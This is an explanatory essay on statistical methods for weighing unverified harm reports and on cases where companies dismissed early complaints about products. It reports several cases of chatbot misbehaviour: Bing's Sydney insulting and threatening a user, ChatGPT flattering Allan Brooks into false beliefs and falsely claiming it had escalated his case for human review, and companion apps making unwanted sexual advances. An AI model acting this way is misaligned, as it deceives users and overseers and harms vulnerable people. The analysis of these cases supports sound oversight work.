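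Looking at which words match also helps. If two complaints quote the same sentence from the bear but describe the morning differently, they probably have separate authors. If the parents' own sentences also match, one parent probably copied from the other or from a template.

### The proportional reporting ratio

Drug regulators have combined doubtful reports for decades. Their spontaneous reporting systems hold huge numbers of reports of suspected side effects, most of which nobody has checked. The usual first step is *disproportionality analysis*, which looks for a kind of complaint that makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. One common measure is the *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR). Here is an invented example for chatbots.

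| | Mention sexual solicitation | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports about one chatbot | 12 | 388 | 400 |
| Reports about all other chatbots | 30 | 5,970 | 6,000 |

Solicitation appears in 3 percent of the reports about the first chatbot (12 of 400) and 0.5 percent of the reports about the others (30 of 6,000). The PRR is 3 divided by 0.5, or 6. A standard formula gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about 3.1 to 11.6, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) defines the ratio differently, dividing the product's share of reports of one kind of harm by its share of all other reports. That version gives 4.7 for the same table, so anyone comparing published figures needs to know which version each one uses.

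A PRR of 6 means that solicitation takes up six times as large a share of this chatbot's complaints, not that the chatbot solicits users six times as often. If the company made billing errors and another 3,600 customers complained about refunds, the 12 solicitation reports would be 12 out of 4,000, and the PRR would fall to 0.6 without any change in the chatbot's behavior. Since most of the complaints that FedScoop obtained from the FTC concerned matters like billing, an analyst would do better to compare only complaints about what chatbots said or did.

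The choice of comparison also matters, because a companion chatbot will attract more sexual complaints than a tax assistant. *Semaglutide and Panic Attacks*, an October 2026 study of a diabetes and weight-loss drug, cites an example of how much such choices can change the result, from Lu and colleagues, who used the *reporting odds ratio*, a close relative of the PRR. In the same American database, the ratio for anxiety was 1.30 among people taking the drug for diabetes and 0.49 among people taking it to lose weight. The first figure suggests that the drug might cause anxiety and the second that it might prevent it, but the two groups may differ in how anxious they are or in what they report.

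### Pulling small counts toward 1

Ratios based on very few reports are unreliable. Suppose an analyst expects 0.02 reports of some complaint about a new chatbot, based on how many reports the chatbot has and how common the complaint is overall. If one arrives, the ratio of observed to expected reports is 50, which looks alarming even though it comes from a single person. A regulator who tracks thousands of combinations of products and complaints will find many such ratios by chance.

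*Bayesian shrinkage* deals with the problem by starting from the assumption that most products are ordinary, with a ratio near 1, and letting the data move the estimate away from 1 only as reports accumulate. A simple version adds half a report to both numbers:

shrunken ratio = (observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5)

The single report's ratio is now 1.5 ÷ 0.52, or about 2.9, instead of 50. Solicitation appears in 42 of all 6,400 reports, so an analyst would expect about 2.6 among the 400 reports on the chatbot in the table. The raw ratio of 12 to 2.6 is about 4.6, and shrinkage lowers it only to 4, because 12 reports are much harder to attribute to chance than one.

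More elaborate methods estimate from the whole database how large ratios usually are, and use this as the starting assumption. Tan and colleagues favor methods that also show how uncertain each estimate is. Two drugs might both have an estimated ratio of 1.5, but with a plausible range of 1.05 to 4.95 for one and 1.45 to 1.65 for the other. A regulator who labels both a "signal", the usual term for a possible link that needs investigating, ignores this difference.

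### Why the reports don't give a rate

A parent can't use these ratios to work out how likely a child is to be solicited. That requires knowing how many people used the chatbot and what share of those affected reported it. Suppose the chatbot has a million users and all 12 reports are true. The same 12 reports would mean that 24 users were solicited if half of those affected reported it, or 12,000 if one in 1,000 did.

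Drug regulators often lack good figures on how many people took a drug, but a chatbot provider can count its users and conversations. It can also search a random sample of logs for solicitation, using the reports to decide what to look for.

### Desogestrel and panic attacks

Patients submitted most of the reports behind one drug signal, which linked panic attacks to desogestrel, a hormone in some contraceptive pills. Doctors knew that desogestrel could affect mood, but its official description didn't mention panic attacks. Watson and Härmark (2018), in *Desogestrel and panic attacks*, examined the World Health Organization's global database of suspected drug reactions and found 17 reports of panic attacks in women taking desogestrel without another hormone, compared with one expected from the database as a whole. Adding half a report to each number gives a ratio of reported to expected cases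 of about 12. A wider search for related terms brought the total to 25 reports.

Of the 22 reports that gave the reporter's background, 19 came from consumers or other people without medical training, partly because Watson and Härmark had been screening mainly for patients' reports. But the patients did notice a link that doctors could easily miss, because it often became clear only after a woman stopped taking the pill. Until she stopped, one woman had attributed her attacks to her life situation.

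The details of the individual reports are better evidence than the count. In 17 cases, desogestrel was the only drug listed, and in 17 the woman had recovered or was recovering after stopping it. Where the timing was known, the median delay between starting the pill and the first symptoms was 15 days. One woman's psychiatric problems returned when she restarted it. But panic attacks often go away by themselves, and a woman who recovers after stopping a pill has more reason to report it than one who doesn't.

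Nobody seems to have settled the question since. *Hormonal contraception and mental health*, a 2026 review, describes the data on hormonal contraception and panic disorder as limited. It mentions two women who developed panic symptoms on a different type of pill and recovered after stopping. It also cites a survey of American women in which those taking oral contraceptives had lower rates of nearly every mental disorder measured. The survey is weak evidence against the signal, because women who panic on the pill may stop taking it and no longer count as users.

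Researchers did run a study that could estimate the risk of another suspected effect of desogestrel, meningioma, a usually benign tumor of the brain's lining. The European Medicines Agency's *Direct healthcare professional communication* gives the result as one additional case for every 67,300 women. A woman choosing a contraceptive can use this figure, but she can't work out her risk of a panic attack from 17 reports where one was expected.

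### Collecting reports about AI systems

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for AI. In *aggregated individual reporting*, people who have dealt with a particular AI system report experiences they think were harmful, and an administrator combines the reports over time to learn how the system behaves. The administrator decides in advance what pattern would lead to action. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body such as a regulator or charity. A developer can look up records and fix the fault, but may hide the findings. An outside body is harder to silence, but has little information beyond the reports and often runs out of money.

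The proposal excludes collections of news stories about AI accidents, because these cover many systems and are too varied to show how any one behaves. Dai and colleagues know of no public reporting system for AI in mainstream use that meets their definition. They argue that social media served this purpose informally in April 2025, when users complained that an update had made ChatGPT flatter them and endorse dangerous ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update by April 29, about a week after releasing it. The posts were funny or outrageous enough to spread widely. A fault that affects only a small group, such as four-year-olds who speak Portuguese to a toy bear, probably wouldn't get the same attention.

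### Testing after every report

An administrator can also test for patterns while the reports are still coming in. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a way to detect whether some group of users appears too often among the people who report harm. Suppose 10 percent of a chatbot's users are under 13. The developer chooses a factor, *β*, for how much over-representation to tolerate. If *β* is 2, the two hypotheses are:

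- *null hypothesis*: children make up less than 20 percent of reporters (*β* times their share of users)
- *alternative*: children make up more than 20 percent of reporters

An ordinary statistical test assumes that someone decides beforehand how much data to collect. A developer who checks after every report gets many chances to be fooled by a lucky streak. One of the versions that Dai and colleagues tested avoids this by treating the evidence as a gambler's money. The developer starts with an imaginary $1 and bets on who will send the next report. Each report multiplies the money by

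1 + *λ*(*x* − 0.2)

where *x* is 1 if the report comes from a child and 0 otherwise, and *λ* is the size of the bet. With *λ* at 0.5, a child's report multiplies the money by 1.4 and any other report multiplies it by 0.9. If exactly 20 percent of reports come from children, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9, which is 1, so the developer can't expect to make money. The chance of *ever* reaching $10 is then at most 1 in 10. The stopping rule is therefore to raise the alarm at $10, which keeps the risk of a false alarm to 10 percent no matter how often the developer looks. If half the reports come from children, this takes about 20 reports. The real method adjusts the size of the bet as it goes.

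To watch 29 groups at the same 10 percent risk, the developer makes a separate bet on each and raises the threshold from $10 to $290. Because the money grows by multiplication, reaching $290 takes about 50 reports, only 2.5 times the 20 needed to reach $10. The groups can overlap, and the developer can define them by anything it knows about all its users. Grouping them by persona or model version might point to the cause of a fault as well as the users it affects.

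The test assumes that the developer knows each group's share of users. In its basic form, it also assumes that reports arrive independently from an unchanging mix of people. To infer harm from reports, the developer must also make an assumption about how readily a group complains, which can't be determined from the reports alone. If a group is over-represented among reports by a factor of *β*, and reports the same amount of harm at most *b* times as readily as the average user, its true risk is at least *β* ÷ *b* times the average. For example, if *β* is 1.75 and *b* is 1.25, the group's risk is at least 1.4 times the average.

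### Myocarditis and mortgages

Dai and colleagues first ran the betting test on past American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Researchers eventually established that young men were at higher risk. With 29 age and sex groups and *β* set to 2, the test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on March 23, 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on May 8, after 241. A less strict test needed only 34 reports for the men. This is impressive, but the test would not have discovered the problem by itself, because somebody first had to know to look for myocarditis.

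The second trial used 2019 mortgage data from three large American lenders. The applicants had no reporting system, so the researchers simulated which of the 183,000 rejected applicants would complain. They wanted to find groups, defined by race, sex and age, in which lenders rejected unusually many financially healthy applicants. With *β* at 1.2 and financially healthier people more likely to complain, the betting test raised its first alarm after an average of 638 reports. The first group it flagged had on average 1.7 times the overall risk. With *β* at 1.8, the test needed more than 16,000 reports.

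The less strict test did badly in one simulation, where people in worse financial health were more likely to complain. With *β* at 1.6, the first group it flagged had only 1.05 times the average risk, which is almost no disparity. The researchers could see this only because they had the full loan records. An alarm from this kind of test is therefore a reason to check the full records.

Comparing groups will also miss a fault that affects everyone equally. If the bear begs every child to stay, no group will stand out, however many complaints come in. The developer would have to notice the total rising, or compare the bear with other toys.

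### How the counts go wrong

The invented PRR of 6 would change greatly if the 12 solicitation reports were not what they seemed, or if a news story prompted more of them.

| What happens | Reports mentioning solicitation | PRR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 of 400 | 6 |
| A viral story leads 40 people to repeat it as their own | 52 of 440 | 24 |
| The 12 reports turn out to describe five events | 5 of 393 | 2.5 |

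Shrinkage only guards against chance, so it doesn't correct for reports that copy the viral story. With 52 reports, the analysis would look more certain than before. Drug researchers call the effect of publicity on reporting *notoriety bias*. *Semaglutide and Panic Attacks* criticizes four earlier analyses for not separating reports made before a July 2023 regulatory notice from those made after it. An analyst can calculate the ratio using only reports from before the story broke, then check the later ones for details that the story didn't contain.

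Organized campaigns are harder to deal with because their members may have genuine complaints. The people who sent the FTC nearly identical letters about GPT-4o had lost a model they liked. Dai and colleagues also worry about people trying to game a reporting system, as when crowds flood a product with bad reviews. An analyst can count a shared letter once, then ask each sender for one of their own conversations with the chatbot and count anyone who supplies one as a separate witness.

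People can file duplicate reports without bad intent. A mother may write to the company while the father writes to a regulator and a grandparent leaves a review. Merging the duplicates in the table lowers the PRR to 2.5, and the confidence interval now just includes 1, so chance becomes a possible explanation. Matching duplicates by account, device and time is safer than matching them by similar wording. Two families who heard the same strange sentence will both quote it, and merging their reports would discard the best evidence.

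Wording is even less useful when AI writes the complaints. One person can have a chatbot write 50 complaints in 50 styles, so differences in style no longer show that different people wrote them. An honest parent may also ask a chatbot to turn rough notes into a letter, and the chatbot may add details to make the story flow. If several parents use the same chatbot, it may add the same detail to all their letters, which would look like independent agreement. A complaint form should therefore ask for the original notes and for a link to the conversation or the time it took place, so that the company can look up the conversation.

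Some groups rarely complain. Suppose small children are 10 percent of users and suffer a harm three times as often as the average user, but their families are only a third as likely to report it. Small children will account for 10 percent of the reports, the same as their share of users, so no test of over-representation will detect the problem. More reports of the same kind won't fix this. The company can learn more by phoning a random sample of families with small children, because this reaches parents who would never have written in.

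## Early complaints that were dismissed

A company can count and compare strange complaints only if it keeps them instead of closing each one in isolation. In several well-documented cases, the first people to report a real fault got a reply from someone who didn't recognize the product or who asked for proof they didn't have.

### "Sidney" on the support forum

On November 23, 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot Microsoft was testing in its Bing search engine. As Mollman (2023) recounts in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, the bot turned rude after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the bot replied, "No one will listen to you or believe you." When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, the bot called this "futile and desperate". Willison (2023), in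 *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, quotes another reply, in which the bot rejected all feedback and added, "I am perfect and superior."

Other testers joined the thread, including one who wanted Microsoft to fix the bot completely or remove it. Another posted an argument with the bot about who owned Twitter, which Al-Sibai, in *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*, dates to December 5. When the user correctly said that Elon Musk did, the bot accused the user of spreading disinformation. The Microsoft representative answering the thread was confused and asked, "Is this regarding a Bing issue?", according to *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023). Microsoft had not publicized the test, so an employee outside the project may never have heard of Sydney, the bot's code name.

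In early February 2023, Microsoft released a preview of a new Bing with a later version of the chatbot. Within days it was insulting people. It also told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney and that it loved him. Roose's column appeared 12 weeks after Gupta's post. GeekWire quoted Microsoft as saying that the trouble tended to arise in sessions "of 15 or more questions", and the company soon limited sessions to five questions. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reports that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. An employee who tried the bot with three or four questions would probably have found it polite.

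On February 19, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, tweeted that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". The next day Ben Schmidt, an executive at a data-mapping company, drew attention to Gupta's thread. Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases.

Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, at first took the thread for a hoax, and Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic. The best evidence that they were is their date, because a hoaxer in November would have had to guess the peculiar tone that testers around the world encountered in February. The name "Sidney" is weaker evidence, since anyone who had used the bot in India could have learned it.

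The cause of the replies is less clear. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* points out that Gupta swore at the bot and threatened to expose it. A representative who noticed the swearing could fairly have concluded that he had provoked the replies. But irritated customers are common, and a search engine should not respond by telling them they are doomed.

Microsoft's account casts some doubt on the charge that it ignored the problem. A spokesperson said the company had been testing a chat feature based on earlier models in India since late 2020, had used the results to inform the new Bing, and was still tuning its techniques. According to The Star's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose*, Microsoft had spent months adjusting its models to fix aggressive replies like those on the forum. That work is hard to reconcile with Parakhin's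 claim of "zero negative feedback", unless the engineers had found the hostility in their own tests. It also doesn't show that any of them read Gupta's post, and Microsoft did not comment on the exchange when Mollman asked.

Windows Central concluded that Microsoft had been either ignorant or negligent. Or the engineers may have known about the hostility, tuned the model until it passed their tests, and thought they had fixed it. If so, Gupta's transcript would have been especially useful to them because it recorded a long quarrel, the kind of conversation in which the fix failed.

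### A robot vacuum in Minnesota

Daniel Swenson, a Minnesota lawyer, was watching television on May 24, 2024, when his robot vacuum began to make a noise like a broken-up radio signal. The app from its maker, Ecovacs, showed that a stranger was using the robot's camera and remote control. Swenson took this for a glitch at first, so he changed his password and restarted the robot. It moved almost immediately, and a voice that he thought was a teenager's shouted racist slurs in front of his 13-year-old son. Swenson switched the robot off, put it in the garage and never used it again.

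Swenson told Australia's ABC News that he complained to Ecovacs within days (*Hackers take control of robot vacuums in multiple cities, yell racial slurs*, 2024). After some exchanges with support staff, a senior employee called and told him "three or four times" that he should have a video. Swenson answered that he had been more concerned about a hacked robot watching his family. He felt the employee didn't believe him, and wondered whether the company was trying to put him off.

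Other owners reported similar incidents. On the same day, the same model of robot chased a dog around a home in Los Angeles while a voice shouted abuse through its speaker. Five days later, another in El Paso shouted slurs until its owner unplugged it. These reports came from different states before any publicity, so they were probably independent.

Ecovacs did investigate, and told Swenson by email that an unauthorized person had obtained his account and password, and that its technicians had identified and blocked the intruder's network address. It later said the likely cause was *credential stuffing*, in which an attacker tries passwords stolen from one website on many others. The company told ABC News that it had found no evidence of a breach of its own systems, and that it had promptly emailed customers telling them to change their passwords.

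This confirmed that an intruder had been in the account, but a stolen password should not have been enough to open the camera or drive the robot, because both also required a four-digit PIN. In December 2023, the security researchers Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke had shown at a hacking conference that only the app checked the PIN, so a skilled attacker could bypass it. They had warned Ecovacs beforehand. Ecovacs said it had since fixed the flaw, though Giese considered the fix inadequate. The intruder may have used the stolen password to get into the account and the PIN flaw to reach the camera. Swenson said that Ecovacs never told him about the PIN problem, and that its staff "just act shocked" when he asked whether this had happened to anyone else.

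Calling this a dismissed complaint is a little unfair to Ecovacs, which checked its records and told the customer what it found. The skeptical phone call is also known only from Swenson's uncorroborated account. But if the call went as he describes, the employee was asking for weaker evidence than the company already had. A prankster could stage a video of a robot moving and shouting, whereas the company's access records contained the intruder's network address.

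### Allan Brooks's two alarms

Allan Brooks, the Toronto recruiter whom ChatGPT convinced that he had made a mathematical discovery, raised two alarms in May 2025, the first of which was false. ChatGPT had told him that his new mathematics could break the encryption that protects payments and communications, so he warned the US National Security Agency, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and several other bodies in emails that ChatGPT helped him write. He heard nothing back. He then described the discovery to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which put the chance that it was real at close to zero.

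Brooks's second alarm was about ChatGPT itself. When he realized what had happened, he asked it to report its own behavior to OpenAI. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". When he asked for proof, it said it had submitted several critical flags and that OpenAI's staff would review the session by hand, but all of these claims were false.

With Brooks's permission, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler read the conversation, which ran to about a million words. Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* summarizes Adler's analysis, which came out that October. ChatGPT cannot start a human review or see whether OpenAI's automatic systems have flagged a conversation. Adler had worked at the company for four years and knew this, but he found ChatGPT's false promises so convincing that he asked OpenAI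 whether it had gained the ability. *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed it had not.

These promises may do more harm than having no reporting button, because a user who believes that OpenAI is already reviewing the conversation has less reason to write to anyone. Brooks still emailed support to "formally report a deeply troubling experience", offered his full transcripts, and said he feared that other people might not escape as he had. By Adler's account, the replies were mostly generic or irrelevant, including advice on how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. Nobody passed the case to the team responsible for safety.

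According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) in Brooks's lawsuit against OpenAI, he had to send several emails to reach a person, but a support agent eventually wrote that the experience revealed "a critical failure in the safeguards". Shorter versions of the story leave out this reply, which means OpenAI did not send him only form letters. The agent's admission is striking, but its weight depends on whether the agent had opened the conversation, which the complaint does not specify.

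Adler also ran the conversation through *classifiers*, programs that label text, which OpenAI had built with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and released to the public. In one long exchange, they flagged 83 percent of ChatGPT's more than 200 messages for excessive validation, 86 percent for unwavering agreement and 91 percent for telling Brooks he was unique. Adler concluded that OpenAI could have spotted the problem with its own tools. These percentages would be more persuasive alongside the rates for ordinary conversations, because classifiers that also flagged half of ChatGPT's messages about a cover letter would be poor at detecting the problem. Adler noted that the rate varied between conversations, and this one may have been among the worst.

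OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT. It said it had since improved the responses to people in distress, with help from mental health experts, and now encouraged breaks in long sessions. After Brooks sued in November 2025, a spokesperson told Canadian Lawyer, for its article *Ontario recruiter sues OpenAI*, that the situation was "incredibly heartbreaking" and that the company was reviewing the filings. OpenAI did not use either statement to dispute what ChatGPT wrote.

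The transcript doesn't settle the lawsuit's larger claim that the harm followed from deliberate design choices. At one point the lawsuit makes the same mistake as the complainants who relied on ChatGPT's confessions. It cites ChatGPT's list of what Brooks had been through, such as skipped meals and calls to security agencies, as a sign that OpenAI knew about his condition.

Brooks told his story to The New York Times that summer. NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes a man in upstate New York, identified as James, who was then trying to free ChatGPT from OpenAI and had spent $900 on a computer to do it. He recognized himself a few paragraphs into the Times article. This is only one case, but it suggests that a company that leaves an early complaint in the support queue can miss a chance to warn other users, since a warning based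 on Brooks's emails might have reached James sooner.

More users have since shared their records. Paech, Lin and Haber (2026) analyzed chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of whom came from a support group. People who report such harm can often document what a chatbot wrote to them when asked.

### Unwanted advances from companion apps

Most complaints about companion apps never got a clear answer. The app Replika offers a chatbot as a friend or partner. In January 2023, the news site Vice reported that people were using app store reviews to complain of unwanted sexual advances from the chatbot. The following month, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's developer to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and such reviews among its reasons. Researchers at Drexel University later examined 35,105 negative reviews of Replika on Google's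 app store and found that about 800, or 2 percent, described this kind of behavior.

Nobody has compared those reviews with Replika's logs, but the reviews are believable because the company sold erotic role-play as a feature, so the app could certainly write sexual messages. Replika removed the feature in 2023, and many users grieved for the partners they felt they had lost. The removal was not an admission that the app had pushed sexual messages on people who didn't want them. A developer reading the complaints would also have had to consider that some users might have started a flirtation and later regretted it. The chat history could have shown who started it.

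For *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), Eom, Renner and Chinn interviewed 20 long-term users of companion chatbots in November 2025. One said they had been using Nomi.AI to work through emotions when the companion developed a sexual fetish. The user tried the company's support and every trick that other users suggested, then deleted the companion after two or three weeks. Another described companions introducing sexual violence without warning, which led to lasting nightmares.

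A few participants also described what happened when users complained. One said a lead developer would tell people on the app's forum that they must have brought up the subject themselves, and that the company deleted critical posts and blocked the people who wrote them. A Replika moderator sent another participant a "wall of legalese" and suggested the user had probably tried to *jailbreak* the app (trick it into ignoring its rules). A third had heard nothing from OpenAI in over a month, though that complaint was about a safety feature the participant found stigmatizing.

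Eom and colleagues chose not to verify these accounts, and their paper is openly critical of the companies. They recruited from online communities devoted to AI companions, where people with strong feelings about the companies are easy to find. The interviews are good evidence that some users felt dismissed, but much weaker evidence of how companies usually respond.

The developer's reply, "you must have said it somewhere", could be right, since a user can introduce a subject without noticing. But the developer could check this by asking permission to read the chat and searching for the first mention of the subject.

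### Stones from the sky

In *Science and Social Intelligence about Anomalies*, the sociologist Ron Westrum examines a much older case of experts disbelieving the public. In the eighteenth century, people occasionally reported stones falling from the sky, which most scholars thought impossible. Westrum dates the start of the dispute to 1772, when the French Academy of Sciences formally rejected three such stones. The German physicist Ernst Chladni published a book in 1794 arguing that stones did fall from the sky, and he met with constant attacks. He would not name the physicists who agreed with him, for fear of damaging their reputations. Scholars generally accepted meteorites only after 1803.

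Westrum argued that the scholars had misjudged people as much as physics. In 1759 John Pringle, a future president of the Royal Society, wrote that if meteors had fallen, strong evidence would have emerged long ago. Pringle was assuming that witnesses report nearly everything they see and that their reports reach scholars, which Westrum called the *fallacy of complete reporting*. Four decades earlier, the Royal Society's journal had printed an account of a meteor striking the ground in Jamaica.

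*Savants and Social Intelligence*, a chapter of Westrum's study, describes a related mistake, the *fallacy of centrality*, in which an expert assumes that if reports existed, he or she would have heard them. In 1784 Charles Blagden, another British scientist, doubted that meteors were solid bodies orbiting the earth, because some would surely have hit it by now. Some had hit it recently, but Blagden hadn't heard about them.

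In his tweet about Sydney, Parakhin wrongly believed that no complaints existed because none had reached him, when there were complaints on Microsoft's own website. He also treated the supposed silence as good evidence that Sydney behaved well, even though many problems go unreported.

Westrum attributed the lack of reports to the strangeness of the events, not to foolish scholars. Reports of less strange events would probably have got through, but these witnesses expected ridicule, and editors declined to print their accounts. Disbelief therefore produced the lack of reports that seemed to justify it. Even in the twentieth century, the meteorite hunter H. H. Nininger found that some people kept quiet about their finds to avoid embarrassment. In one Texas fall, searching raised the known weight of material from 68 pounds to 1,500.

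Users of companion chatbots face the same pressure. One participant told Eom and colleagues that after she posted a screenshot of a conversation with her companion, strangers called her psychotic and threatened her with rape and death. She deleted the post within two hours. Users who have seen this happen will hesitate to complain publicly that a chatbot made a sexual advance, and the company may mistake their silence for satisfaction.

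Westrum later applied the idea to what he called hidden events, including child abuse. In 1946 the American radiologist John Caffey described infants with bleeding around the brain and broken limbs that nobody could explain. Doctors were slow to suspect the parents, partly because each assumed he would know if families in his care were abusing their children. The diagnosis became widely accepted only after C. Henry Kempe and colleagues named the "battered-child syndrome" in 1962. Within about five years, every American state had a law on reporting suspected abuse, and doctors began to see how much abuse they had missed.

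### Why the complaints went nowhere

In the recent cases, the company could nearly always check the story more easily than the user could prove it.

| Complaint | What the user could offer | What the company could check |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta about Bing | Replies pasted into a forum | Presumably, its records of the test |
| Swenson about Ecovacs | His account of what he saw and heard | Who had logged in, and from where |
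| Brooks about ChatGPT | A full transcript | The same conversation, with software to score it |
| Companion app users | Descriptions and some screenshots | The chat history |

A company can reasonably ask for a video or a screenshot, since some users have one, but waiting for it before checking its own records is a problem. Brooks offered better proof than most complainants could, and it didn't help him, so a lack of proof can't have been the only obstacle.

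More basically, the people who received the complaints had no way, or no habit, of passing them on. The representative on Microsoft's forum didn't know the product existed. OpenAI's support staff had a safety team to send Brooks to, but treated his message as a question about settings. In *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs*, Wilkins describes Adler's proposal to staff support teams with people trained for such cases. That would help with a complaint as obviously serious as Brooks's, but Gupta's looked trivial and would have needed someone who knew what Sydney was.

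Staff also tend to treat each complaint as if it were the first. Swenson's complaint came within days of at least two others about the same model. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* recounts that the mother in Utah complained to the FTC in March 2025 that ChatGPT was feeding her son's delusions. Brooks's conversations about mathematics began two months later. Her complaint went into a government database, where an OpenAI support agent would not have seen it. Anyone who had read it would have recognized the same pattern in Brooks's emails.

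Commercial interest is the hardest cause to establish. Ecovacs had a reason to attribute the problem to customers reusing passwords rather than to its own broken PIN check. Microsoft was racing Google to put a chatbot into search. A companion app that sells intimacy loses money if it becomes more reserved. But ignorance would have produced much the same replies in all these cases, and a company that thinks ahead also has a commercial reason to listen. Reading one forum thread in November would have been far less trouble for Microsoft than the headlines in February. The deletion of forum posts would be the best evidence of bad faith, since whoever deleted a complaint must have noticed it, but the only source for the deletions is one interviewee.

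None of these causes requires prejudice against the speaker. Swenson, an adult and a lawyer with no obvious credibility deficit, still felt disbelieved. A child or a psychiatric patient would face prejudice in addition to the same obstacles.

### The dismissed reports that nobody remembers

Such stories don't show that companies should believe the complaints they now dismiss, because only the complaints that turned out to be true became stories. Suppose a company receives 1,000 alarming reports, of which 50 are true, and its staff close 80 percent of them without checking, regardless of merit. If journalists later discover four of the true reports that were closed, the public hears about those four but not about the roughly 760 false reports closed in the same way.

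| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 50 | 950 |
| Closed without checking | 40 | 760 |
| Later famous as dismissed complaints | 4 | 0 |

News readers will know of four dismissed complaints that were true, but 95 percent of the complaints the company dismissed were false. Readers can't estimate that share from the four famous cases, which would look the same if it were 50 percent or 5 percent.

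When a company takes a true complaint seriously and fixes the fault, the case usually doesn't make the news. Amazon's quick response to the penny challenge became news only because Kristin Livdahl had posted the exchange publicly. People who judge from famous cases are therefore likely to overestimate how often companies dismiss true complaints, as well as how often dismissed complaints are true.

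People remember few dismissed reports that proved false, and they remember Brooks's first alarm only because of what came later. The security agencies that ignored his emails were right about the mathematics, but silence may not have been the best response. According to his lawsuit, the silence made him more paranoid at first, and ChatGPT told him that a security agency was probably watching him. He told NPR that his certainty began to weaken when nobody replied. An agency can't have a mathematician answer every such email, but a blunt assessment from Gemini helped him more than the silence had.

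Westrum knew that the meteorite story can be misused. People who believe in flying saucers and sea serpents cite it to argue that scientists reject new things out of habit. Their critics answer that the evidence for meteorites was much better. The scholars who doubted falling stones also doubted sea serpents, often for similar reasons, and they were right about the serpents. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that scientists may do better to ignore an anomalous result than to refute it carefully, because the error behind it can be very hard to find and they have other work to do. His argument is reasonable for a busy laboratory but weaker for a company that can look up a conversation in a few minutes.

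Hindsight distorts the individual stories too. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told different groups different endings, and people rated the ending they were told as more likely than other readers did. Anyone who reads Gupta's thread today already knows about February 2023. The representative saw a user quarreling with an unfamiliar bot, among that day's other forum posts. Judging her fairly would require reading those posts to see how many seemed just as alarming and came to nothing.

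One lesson holds despite these objections, however many of the dismissed reports were true. When staff would give a true report and a false one the same answer, the fact that they closed a complaint is no evidence that it was false. The representative would also have asked whether a made-up report was about Bing, and the advice about changing a name in ChatGPT's settings would have been the same if Brooks had invented the conversation. An engineer who finds an old ticket marked "resolved" should therefore ask what somebody checked before closing it.

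A company could estimate how often it wrongly dismisses complaints by checking a random sample of dismissed ones against the logs. If none of 200 were true, the rule of three would give 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1.5 percent. The sample would still leave out users who gave up before reaching a person, as Brooks nearly had to.

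## Deciding when to act, and what the rules require

The support agents in these cases mostly closed complaints that they disbelieved or didn't understand. But people can act on a report without believing it. A parent who smells gas gets the children out of the house without first concluding that there is probably a leak. How likely a report must be to justify acting depends on the action, and for the easiest actions a probability well under 1 percent can be enough.

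### When a check is worth making

Suppose *p* is the probability that a report is true, *C* is the cost of checking it, and *L* is the loss that the check would prevent if the report is true. Over many such reports, each check costs *C* and prevents an average loss of *p* × *L*. A check is therefore worth making when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, which is the same as

*p* > *C* ÷ *L*

If a log check costs $50 of an engineer's time and could avert $100,000 in harm, it is worth doing when the chance that the report is true exceeds 50 ÷ 100,000, or 0.05 percent. A company that checked 2,000 such reports would spend $100,000 and break even if one of them were true.

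*L* includes only the harm that the check would prevent, which may be much less than the harm the user describes. If the log would reveal the fault only half the time, *L* falls to $50,000 and the threshold doubles to 0.1 percent. If the company has already retired the faulty model, *L* may be close to zero even if the event was severe.

The evidence from medicine and software security supported a starting probability of at least 5 percent, and even 5 percent is 100 times the threshold in this example. An agent can therefore order the check without first deciding how believable the report is.

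A company may still decline to check because the loss falls mostly on other people. If it expects to pay for only 1 percent of the harm, through lawsuits or lost sales, then *L* is $1,000 for the company and its threshold for checking is 5 percent. It would ignore a report with a 2 percent chance of being true, although checking 100 such reports would cost $5,000 and prevent about $200,000 in harm. This is a good reason to require some checks by law.

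### Actions that do harm when the report is false

A log check costs $50 whether or not the report is true, and it doesn't harm the accused company. Withdrawing a product, publicly accusing a company or naming a suspect to the police can do serious damage if the report is false. Suppose the report has probability *p* of being true, and an action does good worth *B* if the report is true and harm worth *H* if it is false. The action is worth taking when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *H* ÷ (*H* + *B*).

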